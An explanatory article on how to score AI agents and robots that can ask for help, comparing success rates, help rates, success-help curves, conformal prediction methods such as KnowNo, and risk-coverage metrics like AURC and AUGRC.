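# How to score agents that ask for help: task success against frequency of requests

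## Agents that ask for help, and why success alone cannot score them

A help-seeking agent is a robot or computer program that works on a task by itself but can stop and ask someone when it is unsure how to go on. The helper may supply a missing fact, choose between options, or take over the controls for a while. For example, a robot exploring a tunnel can call a distant operator when debris blocks its way. Language-model agents, in which a large language model plans the steps and uses software tools to carry them out, can often ask for help too. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) mentions the coding assistant Claude Code, which has a tool for asking its user questions. Agents are usually scored by the share of tasks they complete correctly, but an agent that asks about everything can come first on that measure.

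### How an agent decides to ask

The agent decides at every step of a task whether to ask for help. It picks its next action, estimates how unsure it is, and compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, it acts. Otherwise it asks, takes in the answer and carries on.

The estimate can be crude. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that many working robots rely on fixed rules. Their baseline rule has an exploring robot call its operator when it has moved less than four centimetres in twelve seconds, or when the area it has explored has not grown for ten seconds. This rule catches a stuck robot but doesn't help when the robot can move normally and the problem is in its orders.

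In an example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction fits both, and the metal one could ruin the microwave or start a fire. The paper's system, KnowNo, uses a language model to score several possible next actions, and the robot asks for help whenever more than one scores above a threshold. If the actions for both bowls score above it, the robot asks which bowl to use.

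The two-bowls problem also occurs in software. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent working on a daily sales report without being told which time zone defines a business day. The agent could still write the whole program. If it picks Coordinated Universal Time and the company is in New York, the program runs without crashing but counts every order from 8 p.m. onwards (7 p.m. in winter) in the next day's total. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that in larger projects a wrong guess of this kind carries through into design, implementation and testing, which leaves the user with rework.

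In both examples the action is easy and the request is unclear. Agents often confuse uncertainty about the action with uncertainty about the request. A shopping agent may report low confidence because the shop stocks many similar shirts, or because the customer never mentioned a colour, and only the missing colour is a good reason to ask the customer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the language model rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately at each step. On the scale for the request, 0 means that the goal leaves nothing open, 0.5 that at least one preference is unstated, and 1 that critical details are missing. The agent asks when its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

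Moving that threshold changes how often the agent asks. Matsnev tested the method on household chores in a text simulation, after removing a detail from half of the instructions (leaving, for example, "put a mug somewhere"). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 asked on 62% of the unclear tasks with the threshold at 0.25, 48% at 0.5, and 4% at 0.75. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on a setting that someone chose, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

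The threshold controls the model only loosely, though. It is only an instruction in the prompt, and another model, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, asked on about 98% of the unclear tasks at both the lowest and highest settings. The estimates can also be poor. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every benchmark Matsnev tried.

### What there is to count

An agent makes a help request whenever it stops to ask for information, a choice or an action. The helper is whoever or whatever answers. In tests the helper is often a stand-in, a program that takes the place of a person. For example, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the full text of a software bug report and lets it answer questions from a coding agent that has seen only a summary. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the stand-in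 is a more competent program that takes control at the steps where the agent yields it.

The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent and helper together complete correctly. Unaided success is the share that the agent completes correctly when it cannot ask for help. The difference between them shows how much the help increased success.

The help rate can be measured in two ways. The step-wise help rate is the share of steps at which the agent asks for help, and the trial-wise help rate is the share of tasks in which it asks at least once. If an agent asks one question in a ten-step task, its step-wise rate for that task is 10% and its trial-wise rate is 100%.

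It matters in practice whether requests are counted by step or by trial. Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the robot knew. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps but in 92% of trials. The robot therefore worked alone in only 8% of trials, fewer than a reader might guess from the 58%. KnowNo's success rate was 74%, against 38% for a version that always took its own top-scoring option.

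### Never ask, always ask

Two policies require no judgement at all. One agent never asks. The other asks every time.

If the helper is always right, an agent that always asks gets a perfect success rate, even though the helper made every decision. Trinh and colleagues remark that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, but the success rate doesn't account for that time. If we count only requests, an agent that never asks gets the best possible score, even if it puts metal bowls in microwaves. Measuring success without help doesn't solve the problem either, because it tests the agent with its ability to ask turned off.

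Real models have come close to both extremes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 real bug reports from open-source software and made a shortened version of each that left out much of the detail. They gave models one version or the other and checked whether the models asked any questions in their first three turns. A good agent would ask only about the short reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked about either, even when told that asking questions was critical to success. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same prompt, asked about 94% of the short reports and 93% of the full ones. Qwen distinguished full reports from short ones with 50% accuracy and Llama with 52%, which is about chance. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% with the same prompt.

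A success rate would have scored the two habits differently. In a separate experiment, the same researchers gave the models only the short reports and required them to ask for help, and all six fixed significantly more bugs than they did without a helper. That design was sensible for testing how well models use answers, but it would be a bad rule for a league table, because any team could climb by forcing its agent to ask every time.

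Tests with no helper to ask have a different weakness, which Trinh and colleagues observe in benchmarks that reward only correct execution. An agent that guesses the right time zone for the sales report gets the same mark as one that would have checked, even though the first agent may guess wrong on the next report.

### A worked example with 100 tasks

In an invented example, an agent working alone would get 60 of 100 tasks right. Its makers can choose between a sparing version, which asks for help on 20 tasks, and a cautious version, which asks on 50. Without help, the agent would have failed 18 of those 20 tasks and 35 of those 50. It asks at most once per task, and the helper is always right.

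| Version | Tasks on which it asks | Of those, tasks it would have failed alone | Failures that remain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Sparing | 20 | 18 | 22 | 78% |
| Cautious | 50 | 35 | 5 | 95% |
| Always ask | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, the agent gets 60% of tasks right without help. With a perfect helper, a request adds a success only if the agent would have failed the task alone. The sparing version therefore gets 60 + 18 = 78 tasks right, and the cautious version gets 60 + 35 = 95.

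Ranking the agents by success puts always-ask first, followed by cautious, sparing and never-ask. Ranking them by fewest requests reverses the order. Neither ranking measures whether an agent asked on the right tasks, which is the skill it is supposed to have.

An agent that asks for help on 50 tasks picked at random would, on average, avoid 20 of the 40 failures and reach a success rate of 80%, two points above the sparing version. It scores higher only because it asks more often; its requests are unrelated to whether it needs help, whereas 18 of the sparing version's 20 requests prevented a failure. A success rate combines how often an agent asks with how well it chooses when to ask, and the effect of asking more often can outweigh the effect of choosing well.

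The cautious version makes 30 more requests than the sparing one and gets 17 more tasks right. Whether that makes it better is harder to judge, because it depends on how harmful failures are and how disruptive requests are. The extra requests seem worthwhile for a robot that might start a kitchen fire, but less so if each one interrupts an engineer's meeting to settle the wording of a button.

### Four ways of keeping score

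Researchers score agents that ask for help in four main ways. The first is to draw a success-help curve, which plots success rate against help rate as the agent's readiness to ask varies, as Ren and colleagues did for KnowNo. The second is to report the agent's coverage (the share of cases it handles without asking) alongside its selective risk (the share of those cases that it gets wrong). The third is to subtract a penalty from the score for each request, much as Danesh and colleagues do for every step at which the expert program is in control. The fourth is to score the questions themselves, as Trinh and colleagues do in HiL-Bench, by the share of questions that address a real gap in the task and the share of gaps that some question resolves.

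Two questions divide these methods: what does a request cost, and who answers it?

Wang and colleagues count three drawbacks of a request for help: the interruption, the time it takes to answer, and the delay while the task is unfinished. These don't always occur together, since an agent may get on with other work while it waits, or find the answer in old records and withdraw the question. When one person looks after several agents, a question from one can also hold up another. Jiang and colleagues warn that frequent or badly timed alerts wear operators out, but also that operators who seldom hear from a robot lose track of its situation.

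A success-help curve lets the reader decide how much help a given success rate is worth. A score that deducts a penalty for each request makes that decision in advance, so its ranking of agents is only as good as the penalty chosen. Risk and coverage include no explicit penalty, and a request only removes the case from the share the agent handles itself. Scoring the questions penalises only the poorly aimed ones, however busy the helper is.

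The 95% in the example depends on a helper who never makes a mistake. Ren and colleagues assume a person who helps faithfully, and say that their guarantee of task success fails without one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in for the user may be more cooperative than real users. If the helper in the example sometimes gave wrong answers, the success rate would fall for every version except the one that never asks. The version that always asks would be the most vulnerable, because it relies on the helper for all 100 tasks. Coverage and selective risk would not change, because they exclude what the helper does.

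## Reporting the whole curve of success against help rate

The sparing and cautious versions in the 100-task example could be the same program with two different thresholds for asking for help. Testing it at one threshold would show only part of what it can do.

A success-help curve shows how an agent performs across its full range of thresholds for asking. The evaluator runs the agent at thresholds across that range, measures its help rate and success rate at each, and plots success rate against help rate. At the left end, the agent never asks, so the curve shows its unaided success rate. At the right end, it asks about everything, so success depends only on the helper. Between the ends, success also depends on how well the agent chooses when to ask.

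With the whole curve, users can choose their own trade-off between success and interruptions. They can look up how much help an agent needs to reach 95% success, or how often it succeeds if it interrupts them once every five tasks. They can also easily spot an agent that succeeds only by asking constantly, because its good results all lie at the right of the plot, where the help rate is highest.

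### Asking at random

The obvious thing to compare a curve with is an agent that asks at random, since it has the same helper and no judgement. In the 100-task example, with its perfect helper, 40% of random requests prevent a failure on average, so each percentage point of trial-wise help rate adds 0.4 points of success:

success rate = 60 + 0.4 × help rate

The best possible asker would request help only on tasks it would otherwise fail, until no such tasks were left. The table compares the four versions with both reference points.

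| Version | Help rate (trial-wise) | Success rate | Random asking | Best possible asking | Points above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Sparing | 20% | 78% | 68% | 80% | 10 |
| Cautious | 50% | 95% | 80% | 100% | 15 |
| Always ask | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The two agents without judgement fall on the random line. The sparing version is 10 points above it and the cautious version 15, but these gaps alone don't show which is better at choosing when to ask, because the possible gain over random asking depends on the help rate. At a help rate of 20%, the sparing version gains 10 of a possible 12 points, while the cautious version gains 15 of a possible 20 at its own help rate.

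The steepness of the curve matters too. The first 20 requests add 18 successes, the next 30 add 17, and the last 50 add 5. Most users would want to stop before the last 50, but exactly where is up to them.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on a simulated robot arm in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the arm's next movement will stray from what an expert would do. If the predicted error is too large, a separately trained expert program chooses the movement instead. With π0-FAST, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, the arm completed 62.8% of tasks without help. R2-VLA asked for help at 49.0% of steps and completed 72.0%. An agent that asked equally often but at random completed 65.5%. So 2.7 of the 9.2 points gained came from having the expert choose about half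 the movements, and the other 6.5 came from choosing when to ask.

The straight line from the example doesn't fit this test. A line from 62.8% to a perfect helper's 100% would put random asking at about 81%, far above the 65.5% measured. In one of the four groups of tasks, random asking did slightly worse than no help (70.8% against 72.0%). This is probably because the arm can spoil at one step what the expert did at the step before, and because the expert can also fail. For tasks with many steps, evaluators have to run the random agent because they can't calculate its score in advance.

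In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues also tried using the spread of the model's own action probabilities as the signal for asking. With that signal, the arm asked for help at 59.1% of steps and completed 70.2% of tasks. R2-VLA asked less often and completed more tasks, so it scores better however large the penalty for each request.

### How KnowNo traces a curve

Much of the later work on robots that ask for help is based on KnowNo, a 2023 system that uses conformal prediction. This statistical method turns a model's scores, which can be unreliable, into a shortlist with a chosen probability of containing the right answer.

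First, the language model writes four different next steps. The program labels them A to D and adds a fifth choice, E, for "an option not listed here". It then gives the list back to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. Ren and colleagues score letters rather than whole sentences because a longer sentence gets a lower probability simply for its length.

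Next, to find out how low the model's probability for the right option can fall, the researchers used a calibration set of 400 example situations in which someone had marked the right option. Labelling took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For each example they computed a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model gave that option a low probability.

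The user picks a target error ε, the share of tasks that may go wrong. With N calibration examples, the program sorts the nonconformity scores from low to high and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This value is the conformal quantile, q̂. With 400 examples and a target error of 0.15, it is the 341st score. On a new task, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks for help.

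Suppose, with invented numbers, that q̂ is 0.7 and the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one. The robot keeps options that score at least 1 − q̂, or 0.3, so it keeps both and asks. If the user raises the target error, q̂ falls, perhaps to 0.55. The threshold is then 0.45, so the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and acts without asking. If the user lowers the target error instead, the robot keeps more options, asks more often, and succeeds more often. Ren and colleagues produced their curve by moving the target error from 0.25 to 0.01 in a simulated tabletop task and plotting success against help at each value.

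### What the guarantee covers

The mathematics behind the shortlist is short. If the new task comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 places when sorted among theirs. It falls in the first 341 with probability 341/401, just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is on the shortlist. Writing C(x) for the shortlist in situation x and y for the right option, the guarantee is

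P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

This probability is an average over possible sets of calibration examples as well as new tasks, so a robot calibrated on an unlucky set of 400 examples could fall below its target. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate slightly more strictly, so that the robot would meet the target with 99% of possible calibration sets.

In tasks with several steps, what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as a single example and record the lowest score that the right action received at any step. A cut-off low enough for that step is low enough for all the others. But one hard step lowers the cut-off for the easy ones too, and longer tasks are more likely to contain a hard step.

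The guarantee about the shortlist becomes a guarantee of task success if the person who answers always picks the right option when it is listed. The robot carries out the option if there is only one on the list, and asks the person to choose if there are several. The task can then fail only when the right option is missing from the list, which happens at most a fraction ε of the time.

Task success also depends on whether the robot can carry out the step it settles on. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, where the target success rate was 85%, the robot settled on the right step in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks.

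The proof doesn't depend on how good the model's scores are, so a poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one but has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (without running the physical robot), the planner was biased towards the letters D and E, but still chose correctly 87% of the time. It did so by asking for help on 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

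*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Before any training on the tasks, its small language model met the 95% target with a success rate of 100%, but it asked for help at every step. It was an always-ask agent with a statistical guarantee. Evidence of good judgement therefore has to come from the help rate, not from meeting the target.

R2-VLA gets its guarantee differently. For each candidate threshold, Liu and colleagues ran complete calibration tasks, with the expert program answering requests, and counted the failures. They kept a threshold only if a system that failed as often as the user's limit allows would be very unlikely to produce so few failures. They made this test stricter because they tried many thresholds. Of the thresholds that passed, they chose the one that led to the fewest requests.

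This method counts failures of the whole task, including those caused by the expert's mistakes or the arm's execution errors, so it doesn't have to assume a faithful helper. But the guarantee applies only to a helper like the one used in calibration. R2-VLA reached its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, and got 78.9% against a target of 80% in the twelfth.

Liu and colleagues also warn that raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the help rate, because each action changes the situations the robot meets later. Evaluators should therefore plot success against the measured help rate rather than the threshold.

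### Comparison at matched success

Two methods rarely have the same success rate by default. If one asks for help more often and also succeeds more often, a reader can't tell whether it has better judgement about when to ask or is just further along a similar curve. Ren and colleagues addressed this in their tests on physical robots by matching the methods' success rates before comparing help rates.

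Their main comparison was with Simple Set, which uses the same scores without calibration. It adds options from the top of the list until their probabilities sum to more than 1 − ε. The two methods behave very differently at the same nominal target error. In the food-sorting test, Simple Set asked at 87% of steps with a target error of 0.25. So the researchers searched in simulation for the setting at which Simple Set planned correctly as often as KnowNo, and used that setting on the robots (0.24 in the kitchen, 0.42 for sorting).

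| Test | Method | Task success | Help rate, step-wise | Help rate, trial-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (one step) | KnowNo | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen (one step) | Simple Set | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen (one step) | No help | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Food sorting (several steps) | KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Food sorting (several steps) | Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting (several steps) | No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

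The methods' success rates are nearly equal, so the gap in help rate is a fair measure of the difference between them. KnowNo made 14 fewer requests per 100 kitchen tasks. Evaluators can also match the help rates and compare success, as Liu and colleagues did with their random agent. Either comparison uses only one point on each method's curve, at a shared success rate or a shared help rate.

However, a method can beat Simple Set and still choose when to ask no better than chance. Ren and colleagues did not include a random agent among their baselines, but each kitchen task has one step, so the straight line gives a rough estimate of a random agent's success rate. Without help, the language model chose the right step 62% of the time. Asking at random on 67% of tasks, with a helper who always supplies the right step, would raise that to 62 + 0.67 × 38, or about 87%, which matches KnowNo's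 success rate. Simple Set also got 87%, but random asking at its higher help rate would have given about 93%.

This calculation puts KnowNo at a slight disadvantage, because its helper may choose only from the shortlist and must stop the robot if the right step isn't there, while the imaginary random agent's helper has no such limit. Even so, the kitchen figures show that calibration clearly beat no calibration, but not that the robot asked for help on the right tasks.

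### Why the unit matters

In the food-sorting test, KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set was 14 percentage points when counted by step but only 8 when counted by trial. Each method had 50 trials, so the 8-point advantage is a difference of four trials, which is small enough to be luck.

Which count matters depends on the helper's situation. Someone who answers from a phone while doing something else cares about the number of requests, which the step-wise rate tracks. Someone who has to walk over to the robot, or stay nearby in case it calls, cares whether it can finish a task alone, so KnowNo's 92% is more relevant to them than its step-wise 58%.

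The gap between the units can be far wider. CoFineLLM trains a language model to need help less often. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty whenever the shortlist contains both the right action and a rival, and it recomputes the cut-off as the model changes. Wang and colleagues evaluated it in a small grid world on 400 missions, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". In the table, the share of missions with help is 100% minus the share the robot planned entirely alone.

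| Target success | Training | Success rate | Steps with help | Missions with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Ordinary | 96.1% | 3.7% | 23.7% |
| 85% | CoFineLLM | 97.0% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 90% | Ordinary | 97.3% | 7.2% | 40.0% |
| 90% | CoFineLLM | 97.6% | 4.4% | 29.7% |
| 95% | Ordinary | 98.7% | 12.7% | 58.8% |
| 95% | CoFineLLM | 98.7% | 9.7% | 50.2% |
| 96% | Ordinary | 98.8% | 14.4% | 62.2% |
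| 96% | CoFineLLM | 99.0% | 13.3% | 61.7% |

At the 95% target, the two kinds of training have identical success, so their help rates can be compared directly. CoFineLLM asks for help at fewer than one step in ten, but it still interrupts someone on half of its missions.

The table is also a good reason to report more than one setting. CoFineLLM cuts the step-wise help rate by almost three quarters at the 85% target but by only about 7% at the 96% target, so a paper that reported only one of these results would overstate or understate the method's benefit. Raising the target from 85% to 96% adds only two points to CoFineLLM's success, while the share of missions with a request rises from about 8% to 62%. Many users would be happy with the 85% target, where success was already 97%.

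### Fewer options or fewer requests

Conformal prediction as KnowNo uses it does not necessarily give the lowest help rate. It minimises the average number of options on the shortlist, and only if the model's scores are true probabilities. Shortlists of two and five options each lead to one request. Suppose one robot produces shortlists of 1, 1, 1 and 5 options over four tasks, and another produces 2, 2, 2 and 2. The average is two in both cases, but the first robot asks once and the second asks every time.

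Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work maximise the number of one-option shortlists instead. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, have since done so for classification problems. Their score penalises having more than one option and adds a smaller penalty for each option. On a set of four-choice exam questions, with the guarantee at 95%, KnowNo's scoring rule left more than one option on 67.5% of questions. The new rule reduced this to 58.7%, while the average shortlist grew only from 2.43 options to 2.48.

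A robot using the new rule would presumably ask for help less often and show slightly longer lists when it did. Wang and colleagues tested the rule on exam questions and images, not robots, so the reduction in requests is still a projection.

They also tried counting only the shortlists with more than one option, regardless of length. Under that measure, the best strategy is to give either the top answer alone or every possible answer. On a test with a thousand image categories, this left more than one option for only 25% of images, against 47% under KnowNo's rule, but each of those shortlists contained all thousand labels, so the helper would have to classify the image from scratch. A curve of success against help rate therefore can't show how much work each answer takes. Ren and colleagues plotted success against average shortlist size as well as against help rate, which partly captures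 that work.

### Crossing curves and help rates that don't transfer

In the tabletop simulation, no method was best across the whole curve. One alternative, Ensemble Set, gave the language model the same question in 20 different prompts and counted how often it chose each option. It did well when help was scarce but then stopped improving, because in some situations none of the 20 prompts produced the right option. That option then scored zero, and more requests for help couldn't recover it. Ensemble Set also took 20 times the computation. Another method prompted the model to output whether it was certain or uncertain. It compared well at some success levels, but it has no setting for adjusting how often it asks for help, so it yields only a single point on the plot.

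When curves cross like this, the methods rank differently at different levels of help, which a single score can't show. A user who knows the success rate they need can compare the methods at that rate and ignore the rest of the plot. Some people still object that crossings leave no overall winner. That objection is stronger for a league table, which must rank one method first.

A more serious problem is that a help rate depends on the whole set-up, so a rate reported in one paper can't be assumed to hold in another. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) applied KnowNo's method to teams of household robots, using models that are now several generations old. With the same planning method and the same 90% target, the planner needed help on 4.4% of decisions with GPT-3.5, 8.9% with Llama 3-8b and 25% with Llama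 2-7b.

How the researchers divided the task mattered just as much. With two robots and 28 possible actions each, a planner can choose both actions at once from 784 combinations, or let the robots take turns choosing from 28. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches at the 90% target with Llama 3-8b. The joint planner had a help rate of 30%, and the turn-taking planner had a help rate of 8%. Part of that gap may come from how decisions were counted. Turn-taking involves two decisions where the joint planner makes one, so if each robot's decision counts separately, 8% of decisions could mean requests at up to 16% of time steps. Even at 16%, the turn-taking planner's rate would be lower than the joint planner's by about half, rather than by nearly three quarters.

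Help rates from different models can mislead even within one paper. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a small model called MiniVLA asked for help at 20.8% of steps on average and π0-FAST at 49.0%. This doesn't show that MiniVLA is more independent, because the researchers set higher targets for π0-FAST, which was better to begin with. Without any help, π0-FAST completed 62.8% of tasks, the same share that MiniVLA completed with help. On a plot of success against help, π0-FAST's starting point is level with MiniVLA's result and well to the left of it.

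### Separating needless requests from useful ones

The horizontal axis of the curve combines requests the agent needed to make with requests it didn't. To separate them, we can calculate one help rate for the tasks the agent would have failed without help and another for the tasks it would have got right. In the 100-task example, the sparing version asks on 18 of the 40 tasks it would have failed (45%) and on 2 of the 60 it would have got right (3%). The cautious version asks on 35 of the 40 (88%) and 15 of the 60 (25%). It succeeds more often but also causes many more needless interruptions, which the overall help rates of 20% and 50% alone don't show.

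If the helper is perfect, a reader could calculate these figures from the curve, because every needed request turns a failure into a success. If the helper sometimes errs, that calculation no longer works, so the evaluator has to report the two rates separately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did something close to this in their bug-report test and found that Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost every report, full or shortened.

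For robots, a distinction much like Matsnev's separates unclear instructions from hard decisions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) credits a 2024 method called introspective planning with telling the two apart. KnowNo's shortlist can't do this, because it grows in the same way whether the user forgot to say which bowl or gave a clear instruction to a weak model.

Reporting is still uneven in the newer work. The main results for CoFineLLM show help per step and per mission but include no random agent. The R2-VLA results include one but measure help only per step. Both systems ask for help less than their rivals, but neither set of results separates clear instructions from unclear ones, so readers cannot tell how many of the remaining requests were the user's fault and how many the robot's.

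## Scoring only the work the agent keeps: risk and coverage

A better helper raises an agent's success-help curve even when the agent itself has not improved. Risk-coverage analysis leaves the helper out by counting only the tasks that the agent completes without asking and measuring how often it gets them wrong.

The argument for scoring only the work an agent keeps is that nobody is watching for errors in it. An agent that asks for help already has someone's attention, but when it doesn't ask, its user will probably accept the result. A sales report with the wrong time zone then goes straight to the people who rely on it. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call such errors silent failures and treat preventing them as the general goal of any system that may decline to answer.

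An evaluator can also measure risk and coverage without building a stand-in or paying people to answer the agent's questions. The evaluator runs the agent once on every task without letting it ask for help, and records whether it succeeded and how confident it was. From these records, the evaluator can work out which tasks the agent would have kept at any confidence threshold.

The method comes from classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as images into categories) that can also abstain. In a 1970 model, Chow gave each abstention a penalty and minimised the total. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this penalty is hard to set when errors and abstentions are measured in different units. Later researchers avoided the problem by measuring how many inputs the classifier accepts and how often it is wrong about those. Zhou, Van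 Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, credit the curve that plots one against the other to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper on selective classification.

### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Suppose an agent faces N tasks, keeps K of them (that is, completes them without asking) and gets E of those wrong. Then

coverage = K / N

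selective risk = E / K

generalised risk = E / N = coverage × selective risk

Selective risk is the figure to look up when the agent has returned a result without asking and the user wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Generalised risk suits someone who hasn't handed over the task yet and wants to know the chance of ending up with an error that nobody flagged. The 100-task example gives these values:

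| Version | Tasks kept | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 100 | 40 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Sparing | 80 | 22 | 80% | 27.5% | 22% |
| Cautious | 50 | 5 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Always ask | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The cautious version scores lower on both kinds of risk than the sparing one, but it keeps 30 fewer tasks. Reporting risk without coverage would be as easy to exploit as reporting success without a help rate, since an agent that kept only its easiest task could have a selective risk of zero.

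To get from risk to success, we have to bring the helper back in. If the helper finishes every task the agent passes on, then

success rate = coverage × (1 − selective risk) + (1 − coverage) × helper's success rate

If the helper is always right, this simplifies to 1 − generalised risk, which gives the earlier figures of 78% for the sparing version and 95% for the cautious one. If the helper is right only 90% of the time, the sparing version falls to 76% and the cautious version falls to 90%, which is no better than asking about everything.

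Asking a weak helper more often can make the results worse. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a language model that was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, only 2.6% were wrong. When its developers passed its least confident 10% of answers to another model, Gemma 4 31B, combined accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.4%. Passing on 50% lowered it to 87.7%, because Gemma was right only 87.5% of the time on its own. Selective risk doesn't reflect that loss because it covers only the answers the first model kept.

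### Building the curve by sorting

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator sorts the N tasks by the agent's confidence, highest first, and plots a point after each one. After k tasks, coverage is k/N and selective risk is the fraction of those k tasks that the agent got wrong. Selective risk is therefore either 0 or 100% after the first task. After the last, coverage is 100% and selective risk equals the agent's ordinary error rate.

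If an agent's confidence is unrelated to its success, the curve is flat on average, at 40% in the 100-task example. If the agent is usually more confident when it is right, the curve starts low and climbs.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces all this to one number. Writing r(c) for the selective risk at coverage c,

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

This is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if the coverage were chosen at random, with every level equally likely.

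Most users have a particular level of risk or coverage in mind. A hospital that can tolerate 5% errors cares about the part of the curve near that level, and an agent can do badly there even if its average over the whole curve is good. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which describes training a language model with AURC as its reward, acknowledges that a better AURC doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular level of risk.

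AURC also requires a threshold that the evaluator can move. Language models that learn from training when to abstain have no such threshold, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares their selective risk with that of threshold-based methods at matched coverage.

### Too much weight on confident errors

A more serious flaw of AURC is that it gives every point on the curve the same weight, even though the points at the top of the sorted list rest on only a few tasks. If the agent gets its most confident task wrong and the next three right, selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and 25%, and each of these values counts as much as any later one.

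Zhou and colleagues show how much such an error counts. They rewrite AURC as an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of tasks on which the agent was no more confident than on this one. The weights average 1 but grow without limit as G approaches 1. In a test of 100 tasks, their finite-sample formula gives a weight of 5.2 to an error on the task the agent was most confident about, and about 0.7 to an error on a task of median confidence.

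Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalised risk instead. An error then adds 1/N to every point from its own position onwards, so one on the most confident task counts about twice as much as one in the middle, rather than seven times as much. For tasks that are simply right or wrong, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) has a short formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

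Here acc is the agent's unaided success, meaning its accuracy when it keeps every task. AUROC is the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 when confidence orders the tasks randomly and 1 when the ordering is perfect.

With an accuracy of 0.6, as in the 100-task example, the second term is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08. No ordering can remove this term, because an agent that keeps every task also keeps all its errors. The first term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 for random ordering and zero for perfect ordering. AUGRC is therefore 0.20 with random ordering and 0.08 with perfect ordering.

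If the four versions in the example are one agent at four thresholds, joining their points with straight lines gives an AUGRC of about 0.115. With a perfect helper, this means an average success rate of 88.5% across all trial-wise help rates.

Traub and colleagues show how the two areas differ by ordering 20 predictions in three ways. An invented example with three agents and ten tasks produces the same pattern. Position 1 is the task the agent was most confident about.

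| Agent | Positions of its errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.165 |

A and B are equally accurate and order their tasks equally well, but B's AURC is half of A's. C is less accurate than A and orders its tasks worse, yet its AURC is also better than A's. A and B have the same AUGRC, and C has the worst.

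AURC and AUGRC both penalise confident errors most, but AURC does so more steeply. A heavy penalty is defensible because only a very strict threshold will catch these errors. But a handful of them shouldn't decide a ranking, because the test itself may be wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that AURC ranked one method above a second that was more accurate and better at ordering its answers by confidence. The second method made 446 errors, and just a few confident ones raised its AURC significantly. The photographs behind those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. An agent benchmark with a few faulty answer keys could easily have the same problem.

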